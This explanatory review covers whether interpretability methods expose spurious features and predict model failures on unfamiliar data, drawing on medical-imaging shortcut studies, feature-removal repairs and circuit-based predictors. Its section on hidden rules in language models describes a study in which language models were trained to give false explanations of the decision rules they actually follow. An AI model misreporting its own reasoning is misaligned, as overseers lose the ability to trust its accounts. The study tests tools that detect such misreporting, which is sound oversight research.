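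### When simplicity hurts transfer

The same preference for simple models can cause failures in new settings. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that their argument for additive models holds only if the training data vary enough to rule out simpler functions that are wrong elsewhere. Suppose a drug's benefit at dose *x* is 10*x* − *x*², but the training data cover only doses from 0 to 2. The straight line 8*x* is off by at most 1 in that range, so if the data are slightly noisy, a method that prefers simple models will probably choose it. At a dose of 10, the line predicts a benefit of 80, but the true benefit is 0.

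Simplicity can also hurt under a correlation shift, by leaving a model with only the misleading feature. In the diagnosis example, the ward code was right for 95% of patients at the training hospital and 10% at the new one. Suppose half the patients have the disease and the record contains three blood markers. Each marker is right for 80% of patients at both hospitals, and their errors are independent. A developer who allows only one feature will choose the ward code, and the model will be right for 10% of patients at the new hospital.

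A model that uses all four features can do better. At the training hospital, each marker multiplies the odds of its answer by 4, and the ward code multiplies them by 19. Three markers that agree give odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, enough to outweigh the code, but two against one give only 4. The best rule is therefore to follow the code unless all three markers contradict it. This rule is right for 96.8% of patients at the training hospital. At the new hospital its accuracy is

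0.1 × (1 − 0.2³) + 0.9 × 0.8³ = 56%

This is still poor, but much better than 10%, and the gain comes from features that the simpler model left out.

A real model with few concepts failed in a similar way. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes tests on photographs in which most of the beds in training had cats on them, while the beds in testing appeared with dogs. The researchers limited a linear concept model to a small number of concepts, then removed the misleading "cat" concept without retraining. The model's accuracy on beds dropped to zero because it had no other way to recognise them. The paper's alternative model, with the same limit on concepts, reached an average accuracy of 83.1% across six such shifts, 5 points above the linear model. A model with few concepts can therefore avoid this failure, but it must have learned another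 way to recognise the object.

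## Can inspecting a model expose features that will fail elsewhere?

Inspecting a model can expose features that will fail in a new setting, but it works best when people already suspect what is wrong and can test that suspicion by experiment. In one controlled study, people who had not been warned about a fault did not reliably reject the faulty model, whichever explanation they saw. Removing a bad feature once it is found can greatly improve accuracy where the feature misleads. Training on better data, if they exist, works about as well or slightly better.

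### From inspection to a repaired model

The repair of the asthma rule is a simple case of a more general procedure. It has four steps, and each rests on assumptions.

1. Find out which features the model uses. This assumes that the inspection method describes what the model really computes, and that people can recognise the features it picks out.
2. Judge which features will still predict the answer in the new setting. This assumes that the inspector knows something about that setting.
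3. Remove the other features. This assumes that they are separate enough from the useful ones to remove alone, and that the model has learned something else to rely on, unlike the bed classifier that lost its "cat" concept.
4. Test the repaired model. This requires labelled examples from the new setting, or at least from one where the suspect feature no longer goes with the answer. As with the asthma term, a test on familiar data can make the repair look like a mistake.

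When a misleading feature predicts the answer perfectly in training, someone has to know that the feature is irrelevant, because the training data can't show it. Suppose a hospital X-rays every infected patient on one machine and everybody else on another. A model that recognises the machine and a model that recognises the disease will give the same answer for every training image, so the data give no reason to prefer the second.

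### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied a milder version of this problem. They trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. The network's AUC, the same measure of ranking as in the 1990s pneumonia project, was 0.931 on new images from these two institutions and 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

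The first figure, from the combined test, overstated how well the network detects pneumonia. Its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The combined figure is higher than both because a model can do well on the combined test just by recognising the hospital. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in that test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. If we pair each case with each non-case, the case comes from Mount Sinai and the non-case from the NIH in 0.92 × 0.80 = 74% of pairs, and the program ranks all of these correctly. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital, and the program is right half the time. Its AUC is therefore about 0.74 + 0.12 = 0.86, and Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for such a program.

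A network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of images from these two institutions. Heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Painting over the token would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty. The unwanted information is spread over most of the image, which makes the third step of the procedure difficult.

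The researchers had more success changing the training data. They drew samples in which both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, and the resulting network scored 0.739 on familiar hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 99% of the cases came from Mount Sinai, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. So balancing the data almost eliminated the gap, partly by lowering the score on familiar hospitals. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

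### Text markers and shoulders in COVID-19 models

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had trained on a collection that took its COVID-19 images from one source and its other images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a collection by combining 408 images of infected patients, taken from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 NIH images of people without the disease. They also assembled a second dataset with images only from the region of Valencia in Spain, though the COVID-19 images and the others still came from separate collections.

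DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each of two datasets and tested them on both. They report that AUC fell from 0.992 on familiar images to 0.76 on outside images for one training set, and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing.

Misleading features were the best remaining explanation for the drop. The networks' complexity does not seem to be the cause, because two simpler models, one of them a logistic regression on features from a pretrained network, had a gap just as large. The label might have meant different things in the two datasets, since some infected patients have normal-looking lungs, but counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 did not close the gap. The outside test could not identify which features were misleading.

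The researchers used saliency maps to look for features that would fail elsewhere. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers on the X-ray, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers also trained a generative network to redraw images of uninfected patients to look like those of infected patients, and the reverse. The network altered the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also added or removed markers and changed the image borders.

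They then checked these leads by editing X-rays. In one test they swapped the text markers of an infected and an uninfected patient. The network's log odds that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to almost 50%. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only about four had a larger effect. They also moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in images of infected patients. This raised the log odds from −11.24 to −4.77. The effect was again larger than for nearly all random patches, but the predicted probability was still below 1%, so position alone would not have changed this patient's diagnosis. Both tests measured the effect only for particular images.

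The outside test measured how much accuracy the networks lost, while the maps and edits identified features that contributed to the loss. Inspection also exposed a possible shortcut that the outside test had partly hidden. Patients' positions differed between infected and uninfected groups in both datasets, so a network that relied on position would keep some of its accuracy on the outside images. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, with AUCs of about 0.95 or more. Either could serve as a shortcut if it was correlated with COVID-19 in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, but this is a rough estimate because they did not measure how much of the outside accuracy was due to shortcuts.

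The researchers had good reasons for suspicion before they made any saliency maps, because they knew how the training data had been assembled and had seen the networks fail on outside data. Janizek also warned, in a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering, that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that "problems only become clear once you look at many images".

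Some shortcuts, such as differences in sharpness or contrast, have no specific location in an image for a map to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found both differences between infected and uninfected patients' images in COVIDx, a widely used open collection. It tested whether "detective" models, each sensitive to one kind of difference, could separate the two groups. The same test found neither shortcut in three other datasets that medical professionals had curated. People can inspect data this way before training a diagnostic model.

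### When nobody suspects the feature

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people who don't already know which spurious feature to look for. To make a network that estimates age group from hand X-rays rely on a spurious feature, they pasted a hospital tag onto the X-rays of all the youngest patients. They called a network faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays made it switch to the youngest group more than 85% of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10% of the time. They trained other networks to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

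They tested three kinds of explanation: saliency maps, concept activation and training-point ranking. Concept activation measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects the prediction. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the prediction.

On X-rays with the tag, the saliency maps of faulty networks highlighted it. The researchers scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, and the four methods averaged between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. But the maps of sound networks, which ignored the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61. A bright spot on a tag is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the tag, which is why the COVID-19 study needed the marker swaps. None of the saliency methods reliably exposed the blurred background.

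If an inspector looks only at images without the tag, no map can highlight it. The inspector could then spot a faulty network only if its maps looked odd in some other way. For three of the four methods, the maps of faulty and sound networks were only weakly similar on such images, with similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39. This difference might help someone who can compare both networks, but an inspector usually has only one and doesn't know what a sound network's maps would look like.

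The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned one group about possible misleading features but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | No warning: sound model | No warning: faulty model | Warning: sound model | Warning: faulty model |
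|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and concept activation clearly rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning, but their table shows a small difference for two of them. Without a warning, people who saw saliency maps or concept activation gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 and the sound one 4, while people who saw no explanation gave both a 4. But a rating of 3 is neutral, so a hospital could not count on these inspectors to stop a faulty model.

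*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to evaluate explanations when the misleading feature is unknown, and rates some of the methods more favourably. The two findings are compatible because an explanation can contain information about a fault that people fail to notice.

### Hidden rules in language models

An inspector can ask a language model how it makes its decisions, but its answers may be false. Tools that look inside the model are useful only if they add something to those answers. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured what such tools add. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions such as whether to buy a car. Each copy followed its own decision tree, which used between one and four of ten facts. Some copies learned to explain their true rule, some learned to give a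 false explanation based on other facts, and some received no training in explanation.

An AI agent then saw ten of a copy's decisions, either alone or with the copy's explanation or the output of one tool. It wrote the rule it thought the copy was following, and a second AI model applied that rule to new cases. The table shows the percentage of these cases in which the second model's decisions matched the copy's.

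| Information besides ten decisions | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the models to explain themselves worked best when their explanations were truthful. Otherwise, the best tools were gradients, computed for each fact, and relevance patching, a refinement of the same idea. Neither sparse autoencoder features nor circuit tracing, which follows how such features influence one another, gave a reliable benefit.

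The gains are larger for the first step of the repair procedure, finding the features a model uses. Zhong and colleagues scored how well the agents named the facts in each rule, penalising both wrong and missing facts. For models without a trained explanation, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. Much of this gain did not carry over to the predictions because an agent also needs the exact thresholds. For example, it may know that a car's horsepower matters but not whether the cut-off is 150 or 200.

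The study also suggests that the other tools did poorly because their scores reflected little of what the model did with each fact. Whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but about 2% or less of the variation in the sparse autoencoder methods' scores.

A simple program that used no internal information also did better than the basic agent. It assumed the rule was a decision tree and took a majority vote among trees that fitted the ten decisions. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, and came within 0.2 points of relevance patching when explanations were false. The tools also helped less when the agent saw more decisions. Relevance patching's lead was about 10 points when the agent saw only three decisions.

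These results come from a small model with artificial rules. The researchers used existing sparse autoencoders that had not been trained on the altered copies, which may have put the autoencoders at a disadvantage. The new cases came from the same source as the first ten, so the study tested whether people or agents can find a rule, not whether they can tell that it will fail elsewhere.

### Removing gender from a job classifier

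Finding the right features is only part of the repair. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) also carries out the later steps, on a classifier that guesses whether a short biography describes a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The aim was to make the classifier ignore gender without using any biographies that break this pattern.

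The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders to rewrite each activation vector **x** as

**x** = Σ *f*ᵢ**v**ᵢ + **b** + error

Each **v**ᵢ is a fixed direction that people may be able to interpret, *f*ᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, and **b** is a constant. Most of the *f*ᵢ are zero for any one input. The error term is what the autoencoder failed to capture.

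The next task was to find which of the many features affected the classifier. The effect of a feature is the change in the classifier's output *m* when someone sets the feature to zero:

effect of removing feature *i* = *m*(with *f*ᵢ = 0) − *m*(unchanged) ≈ −*f*ᵢ × (slope of *m* with respect to *f*ᵢ)

For example, if a feature has activation 2 and the slope is 0.3, removing it lowers the output by about 0.6. The approximation avoids running the model separately for every feature. The researchers used a more accurate version, which averages the slope at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero.

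A person then looked at what each influential feature responded to and judged whether it was relevant to the profession. The method, called SHIFT, sets the features judged irrelevant to zero. In another version, the researchers also retrained the final classifier on the remaining features, using the original biased data. They tested every version on balanced data, where gender does not predict profession. All figures are percentages. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50 is ideal.

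| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Person removes features (SHIFT) | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Features removed using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The worst group is whichever of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses the classifier gets wrong most often. SHIFT with retraining raised accuracy on this group from 24.4% to 89.0%, close to the 91.9% of a classifier trained on balanced data. Human judgement did better on this group than an automatic procedure that used balanced data to choose which features to remove. That procedure reached only 41.5% worst-group accuracy when applied to single neurons instead of features.

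This is strong evidence that removing features by judgement can improve transfer, but weaker evidence that inspection finds unknown faults, because the researchers had introduced the fault themselves. Gender is also unusually easy to recognise as a feature in a biography. A difference in sharpness between X-rays would be harder to spot, and hospital-specific information may be spread over many features.

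Later work has improved parts of the method. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used autoencoders specialised for the subject matter and reports 88.5% on the worst group, against 76.0% for a general autoencoder. But it chose the features using balanced data, so the result doesn't show what a person could achieve without such data. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) finds the relevant features by training a sparse linear classifier on them. Its method needed fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT on the same biographies, but the paper still treats training on balanced data as the upper bound.

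In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues proposed a related method, concept ablation fine-tuning, which blocks unwanted concepts while a model is learning a new task. Like SHIFT, it requires someone to identify the concepts first. A sparse autoencoder may not help with that. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that an autoencoder's features are not guaranteed to include the concept someone wants to remove.

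### With and without labelled data from the new setting

Without labelled data from a new setting, developers cannot measure how well a model will do there, but inspecting it can give them a reason to expect failure and sometimes a way to prevent it. For example, they can test whether a network relies on the markers in X-rays by swapping the markers on two images they already have. This doesn't show how often the markers will mislead the network at another hospital, which depends on how that hospital marks its images. Finding nothing wrong is only weak evidence that a model is safe to use, as the unwarned participants' ratings of the faulty dog-breed classifier suggest.

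A small amount of labelled data can reveal a severe failure with less effort than inspecting the model. In the earlier two-hospital example, a doctor who checked the ward-code rule on ten patients at the new hospital would find about nine mistakes. Detecting a smaller drop takes more data, with roughly 150 patients needed to tell an accuracy of 90% from an expected 95%.

Developers can also avoid much of the problem by training on enough suitable data. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later images from the hospital group that supplied the training data, and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets. The group had collected images of infected and uninfected patients at the same hospitals over the same period, which removed the easiest shortcuts. The AUC on the group's own images was far below the 0.99 of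 the networks in the shortcut study, but it predicted performance elsewhere much better.

The kind of training data matters more than the amount. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) found that adding images from another large collection made a network considerably worse on four of nine diseases in its own hospital's test. Training a network on more detailed annotations of the diseased areas improved its results on outside data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested several network designs trained on public collections and found that all did significantly worse on outside datasets.

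When labelled data are available, inspection can show developers what further data to collect and whether the next hospital is likely to have the same problem. It can also catch shortcuts that work everywhere the developers test. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It would do well at any hospital whose X-rays include treated patients, but could miss the condition in someone who has just arrived at the emergency department. A radiologist might notice the problem if the saliency maps repeatedly highlighted the tube.

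## Can a model's inner workings predict its behaviour on unfamiliar data?

In limited tests, measurements of a model's internal activity have predicted its behaviour on unfamiliar data, often better than its confidence or its accuracy on familiar data did. Most of these successes come from small models or from tasks that researchers already knew how to solve step by step. Some of the best predictors are single numbers that explain little about the model.

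### Predicting a failure does not prevent it

In the two-hospital example, someone who understands the rule "follow B" and knows how the new hospital uses the ward code can correctly predict that the rule will fail there. Being able to predict how a model will behave under a distribution shift is therefore evidence that the model is interpretable, not that it transfers. Predicting a failure doesn't prevent it, but it lets a developer choose another model, send doubtful cases to a doctor or try to remove the faulty feature.

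Researchers have tried to predict whether a model's answer to a new input is right, after the model has processed that input. They have also tried to predict how well a model will do overall in a new setting, sometimes before anyone has data from that setting.

### Checking whether a language model follows a known algorithm

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted whether individual answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters, were right. They gave it five tasks:

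- work out from a short story who receives an object
- say whether a price lies within a given range
- name the country a city is in
- answer multiple-choice exam questions
- obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter when asked which book a passage comes from.

They then changed each task in two ways that kept the correct method the same, such as using a different currency or adding typing errors. They chose changes that made the model less accurate. For example, rewording the story task cut the model's accuracy from 98% to 71%.

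Their main method requires a known algorithm for the task. Suppose a story says that Anna and Ben were at work and Ben gave a book to somebody. A model can solve this by working out whether the answer is the first or the second name, then copying the name in that position. The position is an internal variable, and the researchers looked for the part of the model's activations that holds it. They ran the model on pairs of familiar prompts and swapped part of the activations between them, adjusting which part they swapped until the answers changed as the algorithm predicts. If **r**₁ and **r**₂ are the activations on two prompts and Q picks out the part holding the variable, the altered activation is

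**r** = (I − QᵀQ)**r**₁ + QᵀQ**r**₂

Everything in it comes from the first prompt except the variable, which comes from the second.

The method, counterfactual simulation, copies the variable from an unfamiliar prompt into familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. If the variable holds "first", the model should now answer "Carla" when given a familiar story about Carla and David. The score is the share of familiar prompts that produce the expected answer, so 18 out of 20 gives 0.9. A low score suggests that the model did not compute the variable properly on the unfamiliar prompt, and that its answer there is probably wrong.

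Value probing, which needs less compute, trains a classifier on familiar prompts to predict the variable's value from the same activations. Its score is the classifier's confidence in the most likely value. If the activations for an unfamiliar prompt fall halfway between "first" and "second", the score is close to 0.5.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence in its answer and with ordinary probes. An ordinary probe learns to tell right answers from wrong ones using activations from a convenient place, such as the last token of the prompt, whether or not those activations affect the answer.

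They measured success by AUC-ROC, the ranking measure from the pneumonia studies, which here shows how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. The table shows results for the familiar tasks and six of the ten shifts. Each row's confidence figure is the best of four versions.

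| Task | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: familiar | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 | 0.888 |
| Prices: another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 | 0.777 |
| Story: familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| Story: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
| Cities: familiar | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.908 | 0.603 |
| Cities: prompt in Japanese | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 | 0.691 |
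| Exam: familiar | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Exam: misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
| Harry Potter: familiar | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.774 |
| Harry Potter: reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 0.649 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 | 0.846 |

On familiar prompts, the ordinary probe matched or beat counterfactual simulation on three of the five tasks, but it did much worse after most of the shifts. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts, and its AUC-ROC was on average 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Value probing was much less reliable.

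The ordinary probe probably failed for the same reason image classifiers fail on a new background. It can learn any activation pattern that accompanied mistakes on familiar prompts, even one that has no effect on the answer. When the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the located variables instead, its score on stories with Chinese names rose from 0.607 to 0.806. So part of the more elaborate method's advantage comes from using those variables.

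Confidence can be a worse predictor when the model makes more mistakes. In one version of the city task, the prompt gave two example cities from a single country and then asked about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and confidence scored 0.739, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931.

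The method has a narrow range because researchers must first know the algorithm the model uses. For the exam questions, which cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law, they knew only how the model picks an option from a list, and the method predicted correctness only slightly better than the model's confidence did. They knew the full algorithm for the price and story tasks, but a short program could find the right answer to those from the prompt, so nobody needs to predict whether the model is right. The method also assumes that the old algorithm remains correct on new data. Under a concept shift, a model could compute every variable as expected and still give the wrong answer.

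### Bracket rules that agree on familiar data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict what a model would do on new data by examining it only on familiar data. They trained 270 small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit all the training data:

- Equal count: accept a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
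- Nested: accept it only if, in addition, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point when reading from left to right.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The new strings satisfied only the equal-count rule, so a model's answers to them showed which rule it followed. Some models followed neither rule on these strings and answered based only on the first symbol.

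| String | Seen in training? | Equal count | Nested | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Yes, this type | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| `((()` | Yes, this type | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| `)())` | Yes, this type | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| `())(` | No | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| `))((` | No | Accept | Reject | Reject |

All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the new strings, 66 accepted everything, as the equal-count rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%, as the nested rule mostly requires. Eighteen answered according to the first symbol. They can't have used that shortcut on familiar strings, where it would have been right only about 75% of the time, so their answers there didn't reveal it.

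Li and colleagues looked for signs of the nested rule in the models' attention heads, the components that set how much each position in a text draws on the others. The models gave their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so the researchers measured how strongly each head attended from there to each bracket. A position violates the nested rule if the closing brackets up to that point outnumber the opening ones, as happens only at the third position in `())(`. Some heads consistently gave every violation more attention than any other position, or gave every violation less. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both violations and other positions.

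Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings rejected most of the new strings. But only 68% of the models that rejected most new strings had such a head. The 96% also overstates how useful the head is for prediction, because with some training settings every model learned the nested rule anyway.

A fairer test is whether the heads add anything to what a developer already knows about the training. Li and colleagues predicted which rule held-out models would follow. Hierarchical heads gave an AUC-ROC of 0.85, but a prediction from the number of layers, the number of heads and the penalty on large parameters did better, at 0.95. For models whose combination of depth and penalty was absent from the data used to fit the predictor, the heads did better, at 0.73, while the training settings scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing. This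 second test is closer to the situation of someone who has a new kind of model and no earlier examples trained the same way.

#### Heads that predicted the nested rule but worked against it

The hierarchical heads were mostly of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads attend more to violations only if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise attend to positions that are not violations. Both types were more common in models that followed the nested rule.

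To test whether the heads helped carry out the rule, the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Models with violation-detecting heads then accepted more of the badly nested strings, as expected if those heads had been finding the violations. Models with sign-matching heads rejected more of them, so their attention patterns had been suppressing the same rule that they predicted. Switching off one head at a time had the same effects, but weaker.

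One possible reason is that sign-matching heads draw attention away from the evidence for rejecting the new strings. Each new string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the last position is never a violation, and a sign-matching head attends to the positions where nothing is wrong. Li and colleagues do not establish the cause, but they suggest that these heads either are a side effect of learning the nested rule or malfunction on new data. A side effect can still reliably predict behaviour without causing it.

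Tests on familiar data would have missed most of this. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). A quarter of the sign-matching heads identified on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on new strings.

The researchers repeated the study with 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. In "My cat does like the dogs that do swim", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main one. In "My cat that doesn't bark does swim", only moving the main auxiliary gives a correct question. Models with an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences were more likely to move the right verb on new ones, with an AUC-ROC of 0.76, but disabling those heads made almost no difference.

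Huang and colleagues found that the best predictors were activations that affect the answer, whereas Li and colleagues found useful predictors that do not contribute to the behaviour they predict. These findings are compatible because Huang and colleagues compared different inputs to one model, while Li and colleagues compared many models. A model that answers an input wrongly has often failed to compute something it needed, but any lasting trace of having learned a rule can help to distinguish one model from another.

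### Ranking vision models by their circuits

In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the circuits of vision transformers, which process images. A model's circuit is the set of internal connections that matter most to its output. They derived two scores from these circuits, neither of which needs labelled examples from the new setting. The Dependency Depth Bias compares models before deployment, to help a developer choose one. The Circuit Shift Score is used after deployment and measures how far a model's circuit on new images has moved from its circuit on familiar ones.

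One version of the shift score counts shared connections:

distance = 1 − (connections in both circuits) / (connections in either circuit)

If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 60, the distance between them is 1 − 60/140 = 0.57. A large distance is a warning that accuracy may have dropped. Peng and colleagues report that, on average, the depth score correlated 13.4% better with performance in new settings than existing measures did, and the shift score 34.1% better.

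The improvement over plain accuracy can be much smaller. The supplement to *Inside-Out* gives rank correlations for twelve shifts between the four image styles in PACS. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average over the twelve shifts is about 0.90 for one version of the depth score, 0.88 for accuracy on familiar images and 0.76 for average confidence. Accuracy does well here partly because the models differed so much. Those trained from scratch averaged 48% accuracy on familiar images and 20% on unfamiliar ones, while the best pretrained group averaged 97% and 68%, so almost any sensible measure could tell these groups apart.

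Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compared such scores with a new one that uses no data from the new setting. It extracts a separate circuit for each class of object in each familiar domain and compares the circuits:

score = average similarity of same-class circuits − average similarity of different-class circuits

Suppose a model's circuits for dogs in photographs and in paintings have a similarity of 0.8, and its circuits for different animals have an average similarity of 0.3. The score is the difference, 0.5. It falls if the model recognises dogs differently in the two domains, or if its circuits for dogs and horses become more alike. The table gives rank correlations between the score and accuracy in the new domain for three image collections.

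| Measure | Data from the new setting | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar images | None | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Confidence (ATC) | Unlabelled images | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Agreement between models | Unlabelled images | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Depth score, vision transformers | Unlabelled images | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Shift score, vision transformers | Unlabelled images | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
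| Circuit alignment, vision transformers | None | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Circuit alignment, all 48 models | None | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The circuit scores predicted performance on unfamiliar data better than every measure based on outputs, by a wide margin on PACS. The practical gain may be modest. On one PACS test, a developer choosing models by their circuit alignment score would have had to try five to be sure of including the best one, compared with seven if choosing by accuracy on familiar images.

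Accuracy on familiar images scored 0.73 on PACS in this study and 0.88 in the other, so its usefulness as a predictor depends heavily on which models are compared. In this study, models trained by IRM did best in new domains and plainly trained ones did worst. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that careful tuning removes most such differences, so a set of well-tuned models might be harder to rank. However, Banerjee and colleagues report strong correlations among models that share a design, and among models that share a training method.

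The circuit alignment score also needs several familiar domains. With only one, its rank correlation fell to roughly 0.4 to 0.5. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the score's ranking of models approaches the true ranking as the number of domains grows, but the proof assumes that models with higher accuracy in new domains have higher circuit alignment. This assumption is the main point in doubt, and they support it with the correlation they observed.

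In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun proposes checking whether a language model uses a consistent circuit across inputs. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, study new combinations of familiar parts. They prove that the upper limit on a model's extra error on such combinations is lower if its internal activity responds consistently when one part changes.

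### Geometric markers of failure

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, do not try to reconstruct a model's mechanism. They compare their approach to doctors using cholesterol to predict heart disease before anyone had worked out the biology.

An image network turns each picture into a long list of numbers just before it classifies it. The lists for all pictures of one class form a cloud of points. Chou and colleagues measure the cloud's effective dimension, D, which is roughly the number of directions in which it varies in ways that matter for telling classes apart. They also measure its utility, Ψ, which lies between 0 and 1 and falls if training has squeezed the clouds inefficiently. With P classes and clouds of effective radius R, the number of dimensions needed to keep the classes apart is

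N = P · D / (Ψ(1 + 1/R²))

A smaller N means the classes are easier to separate, so lower dimension helps with the familiar classes, but it may not help with new ones. The researchers trained networks of several designs on ten kinds of object, all with test accuracy between 88% and 95%, and then tested them on other kinds. Networks with lower dimension and utility usually did worse on the new kinds. The researchers interpret this as a sign that these networks had come to rely on too few features.

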